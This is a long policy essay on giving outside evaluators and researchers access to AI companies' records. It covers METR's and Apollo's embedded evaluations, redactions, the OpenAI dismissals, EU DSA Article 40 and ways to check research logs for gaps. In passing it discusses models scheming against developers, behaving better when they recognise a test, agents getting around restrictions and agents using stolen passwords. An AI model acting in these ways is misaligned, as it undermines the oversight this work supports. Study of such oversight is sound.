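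Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can remove only certain categories of information, but it also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories. This is the weak point, because a broad reading of "commercially sensitive" could cover almost anything in a report about how a company trains its models.

### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from conversation. An OpenAI engineer might, for example, tell an Apollo evaluator that staff ignored warnings about a model. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, such as by finding the warnings in the records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

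The rule has a sensible purpose. The engineer may be repeating a rumour, or may know about only one of several teams that handled the warnings. Employees might also talk more freely if they knew a casual remark wouldn't appear in a public report. But the company gets to judge statements about its own failures, and readers learn very little from its refusal. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because the engineer was right, or because the answer would reveal a trade secret. It would be better to make the company choose between denying the statement and calling it confidential. If it denied a true statement, it would risk being caught if Apollo found the records.

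Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether an evaluator found nothing after searching everywhere or found nothing because the company showed it very little. But if Apollo reports that it could not assess a question, readers still won't know the answer.

### The October review

METR's review of 20 October tested how much confidential evidence can change an outsider's view. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic published one version of its risk report and gave METR a fuller one.

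Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

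If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each new model could raise it. A reader who relied on the public version, and accepted both its conclusion and its reasons, might instead have expected the risk to stay low as the models improved.

Readers could do little more than compare METR's reasoning with the public report. They couldn't tell how many examples were withheld or how serious they were. Anthropic could have let METR publish the number of examples, the kind of failure in each and how long staff took to notice it, without explaining how to repeat the failures.

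The reviewers relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written and did not have the deeper access the company had announced five days earlier. They could notice that an example contradicted the company's conclusion, but could not search the underlying records for examples that Anthropic had missed.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

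### The November redactions

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study, but this time Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models.

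In its public report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the real figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3.

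Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In its main analysis, benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because that range is so wide, the conclusion depends heavily on unpublished evidence. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

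Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Protecting such information is one of the better reasons for a redaction, because a report on what makes AI research faster would interest other developers. But the same reason could justify redacting nearly all of such a report. Here too, an independent second reader could say whether the removed evidence supports METR's conclusion.

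METR could still publish unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence they are missing.

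Formal rights don't determine how much the public learns. In October Anthropic had the right to block the whole review but removed nothing. In November METR saw far more but could print only a small part of the best evidence. Deeper access will often lead to heavier redaction, because it gives evaluators the records that companies most want to protect.

### How METR protects what it learns

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless remark by one of its staff could reveal one company's secrets to its competitor. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know which company made it or what it can do. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in private conversations where everyone knows the real name.

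New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The training covers less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or a bet on a prediction market about something the employee knows from work. Even a truthful denial can give information away. If an evaluator says she has no access to one company's new model but declines to comment on another's, her listener can guess that she has access to the second.

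The technical controls resemble those of an enclave. Staff log in with approved devices and physical keys or similar hardware, can run only approved software, and can read transcripts only from models they are authorised to study. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

METR (2026) has disclosed two near misses of another kind. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security. These incidents support the companies' decision to keep the most sensitive records on their own equipment, because an evaluator that collected secrets from several companies would be an attractive target.

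Confidentiality also weakens public debate. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no company is close to a given ability. This is prudent, but it means some of the best-informed people outside the companies must keep quiet when others get the facts wrong.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. By 5 October OpenAI had not named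 the organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. They say he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior people supported the work.

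Wang says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and found that it hadn't. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that are harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the documents and the rules in force at the time. The letter doesn't deny that Korbak and Balesni communicated with people outside the company, but says this was part of their work. The dispute is therefore largely about which communication OpenAI allowed and whether it had told them.

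US congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, said California law protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, and reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were fair.

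Whoever is right, the case makes embedded evaluation harder. Evaluators need engineers who will explain a strange log or mention a problem that nobody wrote down, and an engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say nothing. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A short written rule would protect both sides by allowing staff to tell approved evaluators anything within the agreed subject, on company premises, and by making restrictions on publication the company's remedy for a mistake.

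The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. The first fear proved wrong when OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, but the second is still in dispute.

### The argument for deep and lasting access

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, including how it monitors the model and whether that monitoring covers every use, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it normally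 would.

Apollo wants evaluators to check four claims, which it sets out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Each needs different records.

| The developer's claim | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, scores and checkpoints |
| Strong tests found no tendency towards it | The model itself, and enough time to design new tests |
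| It never happened during internal use | Logs of the company's own agents |
| Staff would notice if the model reasoned about it | Raw reasoning and the monitoring systems |

OpenAI accepted these four claims as the subject of Apollo's pilot, but the two now disagree about how much Apollo may examine. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

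OpenAI says it is providing models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. Both descriptions could be partly true, since a company can supply many kinds of records about the same part of training. But OpenAI's announcement referred to more than one model, including selected public and unreleased ones, and the third claim covers everything that happens in internal use, which Apollo can't test with records from one part of one model's training. Apollo has the right to describe its limits, which should eventually let readers see which description is more accurate.

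A narrow scope can easily produce false reassurance. Suppose a company does twenty training runs in a year, and two of them produce models that work against their developers. An evaluator who studies one run chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing both. If the company chooses the run, the chance could be higher.

### Critics and companies

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is voluntarily letting in credible groups, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. On the evidence so far, that is correct, because six weeks with a handful of models is neither ongoing nor employee-like. OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027, though the two haven't settled the details. Starting small is reasonable when a company has never done this before and has just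 accused its own staff of mishandling secrets. The plan would be more convincing if OpenAI had published a date by which it would meet Altman's commitment.

Gyges thinks METR would achieve little even with employee-like access at Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take back any authority it gave METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

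The criticism of METR's independence is fair, but its two November reports and its October review all contain findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic can tell the evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners. METR says its dependence on Anthropic for access affected some of the drafting of its August report on the Hugging Face attack.

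The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection. An evaluator may work inside the company and still produce nothing that others can use. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss what it can do when other software turns it into an agent.

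Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could tell demanding evaluators from friendly ones. Readers would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust them to get every difficult scientific judgement right.

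In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo prefers to organise the work around specific claims. This approach can clearly show that a claim is false, since a single attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that none occurred. Cotra's approach is better suited to the ambiguous cases that evaluators will usually find. The November redactions are a problem for both approaches, because readers can't learn from withheld evidence or check a verdict on a claim when the company has removed the reasons for it.

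Anthropic defends its practice of showing a few evaluators the safety information it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The evaluators then publish reasoned conclusions and whatever evidence they can. This is much better than taking a company at its word. Whether it is good enough depends on how often the conclusions rest on evidence that only the company and its chosen evaluator have seen.

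### A few insiders or many researchers

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. But researchers at 122 American institutions have written papers using census data. A dozen specialists can't cover as wide a range of questions, however good their access. The evaluators at OpenAI are all studying alignment, safeguards or monitoring, and none has been asked to find out whether chatbots help students learn or whether agents are replacing junior clerks.

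Giving more researchers access also protects against error. If two economists disagree about wages, a third can apply for the same census records and repeat the analysis. By contrast, no other evaluator has the evidence needed to repeat METR's November study. Rotating evaluators or having two teams report separately on the same records would help, but either would increase the number of people who know the company's secrets.

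More outside researchers can't replace evaluators inside the company. A hundred researchers in an enclave could analyse the same file of transcripts without discovering that the company had left out the worst ones. An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer where the other logs are and look for gaps like the one METR's investigators found in OpenAI's transcripts.

Embedded evaluators could do part of their work for other researchers. Before a company loads transcripts into an enclave, an evaluator could compare them with the original logs, check that the sample is random and publish a short statement of what is missing. Evaluators could also help write a public catalogue that describes the company's records in general terms, so that researchers, including those at small colleges, know which datasets exist and can apply for them.

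## Who can require access and who should run it

Anthropic and OpenAI give embedded evaluators access by invitation, and either company can stop inviting them. Social media companies made similar offers to academics several years earlier, and the results show what researchers can achieve when their access depends on an invitation. The European Union has since given researchers a legal route to the largest platforms' data, which will cover at least part of ChatGPT from January 2027.

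### Access by invitation

In 2018 Facebook promised to let academics study how people interacted with links on its network. Facebook worked through Social Science One, a group that two professors founded to select projects independently of the company. The dataset held 42 trillion numbers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

In August 2021 Facebook published a separate report on the content that Americans saw most. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with the data Facebook had given researchers and found that the two didn't match, Engadget reported. Facebook then admitted that the researchers' data left out about half of its American users. The data covered only those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*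 (2021). By then researchers had been using the data for two years. Facebook blamed a technical error.

Such an omission can badly distort a study of misinformation. Suppose false stories make up 4% of the links that politically active users see and 1% of the links that everyone else sees. If both groups see the same number of links, the true share is 2.5%, but a researcher using Facebook's file would have found 4% and could not have detected the error from the file. In an addendum to their research note, Allen and colleagues (2021) describe rerunning a study they had published weeks before the announcement. They could do so because Facebook invited them to review their work and gave them the corrected data.

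Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that year, had let another group of academics study how its platforms affected the 2020 American election. In some experiments, Meta changed what consenting users saw in their feeds. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison observed the project and judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for others, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

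In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says that Meta's staff expected the experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish the papers on them first. He suggests one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring, but he found that Meta mostly kept its promises.

In 2024, researchers outside the project also pointed out that Meta had been using emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the ordinary feed used as the comparison may not have been typical. A study of an AI company's logs could have the same problem if the company changed its model's hidden instructions halfway through without telling the researchers.

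Companies can also end voluntary access. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers obtain data that these companies don't publish, such as people's recommendation histories and internal documents. The research must concern either a "systemic risk", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children or public health, or the company's efforts to reduce one.

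Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first requests. Their team wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for reported posts and internal moderation guidelines, among other data.

A researcher applies through an EU website, separately for each platform. The European Commission (2025) requires her to work for a research institution, protect the data, ask only for what she needs and make her results publicly available free of charge. She must also disclose her funding and be independent of commercial interests.

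A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator then vets the researcher. She can apply to the coordinator in her own country, but it can only give an opinion. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the decision. That was Ireland's media regulator for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

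If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which legally obliges the company to provide the data. The coordinator also sets the technical, legal and organisational terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. It could, for example, require the researcher to use an enclave.

The company has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs, and the coordinator decides within 15 days.

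If they still disagree, they can try mediation. A company that thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. Once access begins, the coordinator can withdraw it if the researcher breaks the terms.

### Results so far

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February, finding that it failed five of seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in a language the regulator accepted. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that Article 40 is a legal procedure and that researchers need their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. That favours large universities,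 much as the census centres do.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, almost eleven months after the system opened, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that coordinators had not yet approved any applications (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

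Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for access.

Because of the delay, nobody yet knows how readily coordinators will accept trade secrets as an objection, and applicants have to guess what to ask for. The Act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial.

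Researchers have had more success with a separate rule, Article 40(12), which covers public data such as posts anyone can see. In February a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International free access to such data before Hungary's elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). The Commission had also fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In July it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

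### ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

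The label matters because many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, is clearly covered, but that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that ordinary chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI could argue the opposite if a researcher asks for conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search the web.

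A psychologist who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice would have a good case for access, since the risk concerns both children and health. A criminologist who studies coding agents probably wouldn't, because an agent that gets around a restriction on a developer's computer has little to do with a search engine. A forecaster who wants compute figures would have an even weaker case. The public-data rule won't help them much either, because chatbot conversations, unlike posts on X, are private.

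### The AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models and has been able to enforce its demands since August 2026. It can require technical documentation, test results and any other information it needs to check that a developer is following the Act. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or with access to the source code. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

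Few independent researchers benefit directly from the EU AI Act's access powers. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can ask it to demand information from a developer. These experts must keep what they see confidential, and their job is to help enforce the Act. Everyone else gets the training-data summary that developers must publish for each model.

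The AI Act therefore gives an inspector strong powers over the records that researchers want, while the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right that mostly covers other records. The EU could add a version of the Digital Services Act's Article 40 to the AI Act. It should first find out why coordinators have approved so few requests, or AI researchers will face the same delays at the Irish coordinator.

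### American proposals

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would create one for social media. The National Science Foundation would approve projects by university and non-profit researchers. Platforms would then have to supply the data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce that duty and set the privacy rules. Congress has not passed the bill, and would have to widen the bill's definition of a platform to cover AI companies.

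Congress could instead ask a statistical agency to collect the records. The Census Bureau can already compel businesses to answer its surveys, though the fine for refusing under the census law is only $500. An agency could survey AI companies about compute each year and let researchers study the answers through the existing research data centres. It would need new staff to handle conversations and transcripts, which are very different from business survey answers.

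The National Secure Data Service is at an earlier stage. A 2022 law required the National Science Foundation to test such a service, which would help researchers find and link data held by different agencies. The law authorised $9 million a year for this until 2027. The service could give AI researchers a single place to apply for access and a tested set of privacy tools, but it has no power to make companies hand over data.

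### A wall between research and enforcement

A company that gives researchers its incident files may fear that a regulator will obtain them. The St. Regis Paper Company faced a similar problem after it filed confidential reports with the Census Bureau and kept copies. The FTC demanded the copies for an investigation, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the company had to hand them over. Congress changed the law the next year to protect such copies, because businesses answer less honestly when they expect their answers to be used against them.

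The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress strengthened in 2018, extends this kind of protection across the federal government. When an agency collects data from people or companies under a promise to use the data only for statistics, nobody may use the data in identifiable form for regulation, law enforcement or a court case against whoever supplied them. An official or approved researcher who wilfully discloses the data faces the same maximum penalties as someone who leaks census answers.

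A regulator could still investigate. If a researcher published a finding that agents often use stolen passwords, the FTC could use its own powers to demand the original logs from the companies, but it couldn't get them from the researcher or the agency. A company with something to hide therefore gains little from this restriction, while an honest one can share records of its near misses without those disclosures being used to build a case against it.

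The wall has a serious drawback for AI research. The law defines a statistical purpose as one that describes groups without identifying their members, and it counts organisations as members. Unless the companies agreed, a researcher could report how often the companies' agents misbehave overall, but not that one company's agents do so five times as often as another's. The 2018 law suits studies of compute and users, but researchers who want to hold companies to account need a version that lets them name companies and still keeps the underlying records from regulators.

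Congress can also remove confidentiality protections. During the Second World War it suspended the confidentiality of the census, and the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. An agency cannot hand over names it does not have, so the law should keep users' identities out of the research file as well as forbid their misuse.

### Trade secrets and the Constitution

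AI companies would probably challenge an American access law in court. Two of their most likely arguments are that the law takes their trade secrets and forces them to speak. In December 2025, xAI made both arguments when it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled on trade secrets in safety data that Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. It held that the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep secret, but not to a company that submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of owing compensation by stating the rules in advance and applying them to future records. Supervised research also reveals far less than publication, provided that the researchers have no ties to rivals and someone checks the results.

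The strength of the free-speech argument depends on what the law requires companies to disclose. Courts are more willing to let governments make businesses state plain facts than opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A law that requires session counts and transcripts would be easier to defend in court than one that requires a company to explain its views on dangerous speech.

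Companies can also invoke the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An access law should therefore let companies object and appeal before they supply anything, as Article 40 does. Users have a stronger privacy claim than the companies, since the conversations are theirs. Lawmakers can respect that claim by leaving the logs with the companies and not giving the government a copy.

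### Four possible hosts

Whoever wins the right to see the records still needs somewhere to study them, and somebody to run it.

| Host | Independence | Security | Speed | Cost | Subpoenas and politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Weak, because it controls the data and the computers | Strong, because nothing leaves | Fast when it wants to be | Low, because it has the equipment | Opponents in court can demand its logs |
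| Non-profit trustee | Strong if the company can't cut off its money | Depends on its budget | Moderate | High if it copies the data | Little legal protection |
| Statistical agency | Strong against companies, weaker against ministers | Strong for surveys, untested for AI logs | Slow | High | Strong protection in court, but governments can change its policies |
| Regulator | Strong against companies | Varies | Slow if companies sue | Moderate | May use the data to punish, and politicians may attack it |

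Courts can order a company to hand over records even if they have never left the company. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

Non-profits are even more exposed. Boston College promised former Irish paramilitaries that it would keep their recorded interviews secret until they died, but in 2011 prosecutors demanded the tapes for a British murder investigation, and courts made the college hand over some of them. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online falsehoods, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional subpoena.

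Governments can also pressure their own statisticians. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and this June the Commerce Department overrode the Census Bureau's choice of method by banning statistical noise. The confidentiality law that protects the records from prosecutors doesn't protect the agency's budget or its director.

Regulators have the most power to get data, but companies and politicians may oppose them. In February 2026, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had seen harmful content. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that the companies sued and lost in October. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the House Judiciary Committee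 in the United States released the European Commission's decision against X and called it a "secret censorship ruling". If a regulator also ran research access, every such dispute would involve the enclave too.

No single host is good enough, but the jobs can be divided. The logs and weights should stay on the company's computers, since copying them elsewhere would give attackers another target. A non-profit trustee should run the independent panel that admits researchers, employ the people who check results, and control the enclave's accounts and logs. The regulator's only power should be to fine a company that withholds data or supplies false data. A statistical agency should collect the compute figures, because it already knows how to stop one company from working out another's figures.

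This arrangement still needs legislation. Without it, the company could evict the trustee, and a court could order the trustee to hand over researchers' notes. Until legislators act, companies could sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel over an unwelcome finding. These would be far better than the present pilots, but they would bind only the companies that sign them.

### Who should pay

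The companies should pay for this work, but they should not choose who receives the money. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditors who depend on the firms they audit. They want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to fund the work. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The law requires listed companies to fund that board, so none can punish it by withholding a fee.

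A levy for research access could work the same way. The EU charges designated platforms for supervision, but it caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Several AI companies spend more than they earn, so revenue would be a better basis. At 0.05%, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay $10 million a year. That is far more than the cost of the five or so checkers that 300 researchers might need, and the rest could support scholars whose universities can't pay.

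The company should also provide computing power, in an amount that the trustee sets in advance and the company can't revoke.

### Checking that nothing is missing

A legal right to data does little good if the company can leave out the most damaging parts. Giglietto caught Facebook's mistake because he could compare the researchers' file with a separate Facebook report, and METR's investigators found gaps in OpenAI's transcripts in a similar way. Researchers shouldn't have to rely on luck to find a second record to check the data against.

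Billing records are a good first check on whether the research file is complete. Companies charge many business customers by the token, and financial auditors already examine the resulting revenue. If customers paid for 10 trillion tokens in March and the research file contains 8 trillion, a fifth of the paid traffic is missing. Billing records don't cover free users or the company's own agents, so researchers would need records of how busy the chips were to check that traffic.

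The trustee could also plant sessions by having its staff open ordinary accounts, use the model for ordinary tasks, and later look for those sessions in the file. If 100 planted sessions all appeared in the file, the trustee could be 95% confident that less than 3% of similar sessions were missing. Even ten accounts with no political activity would have exposed Facebook's error, because the file would have contained none of them. The accounts have to resemble those of real users, since a company that recognised them could make sure to include their sessions. Researchers can also check whether the company's copies match conversations that users donate.

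Planted sessions won't reveal whether a company later deletes a few embarrassing user sessions. To guard against that, the company could compute a cryptographic fingerprint as each session ends. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the session. The company would give the trustee each day's fingerprints before anyone knew which sessions would matter. When a user asked for a conversation to be deleted, the text would disappear but the fingerprint would remain, so researchers could count deletions without reading the deleted conversations. Fingerprints can't show that the company recorded everything, so the trustee needs planted sessions as well.

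Researchers can estimate how many incidents were missed by comparing two searches. Suppose the company's monitors find 40 incidents in a month of transcripts, and outside researchers search the same transcripts separately and find 30, including 20 that the company also found. The researchers found half of the company's incidents, so they probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten were missed by both searches. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kinds of incident, as they might if both used the same model to read the transcripts.
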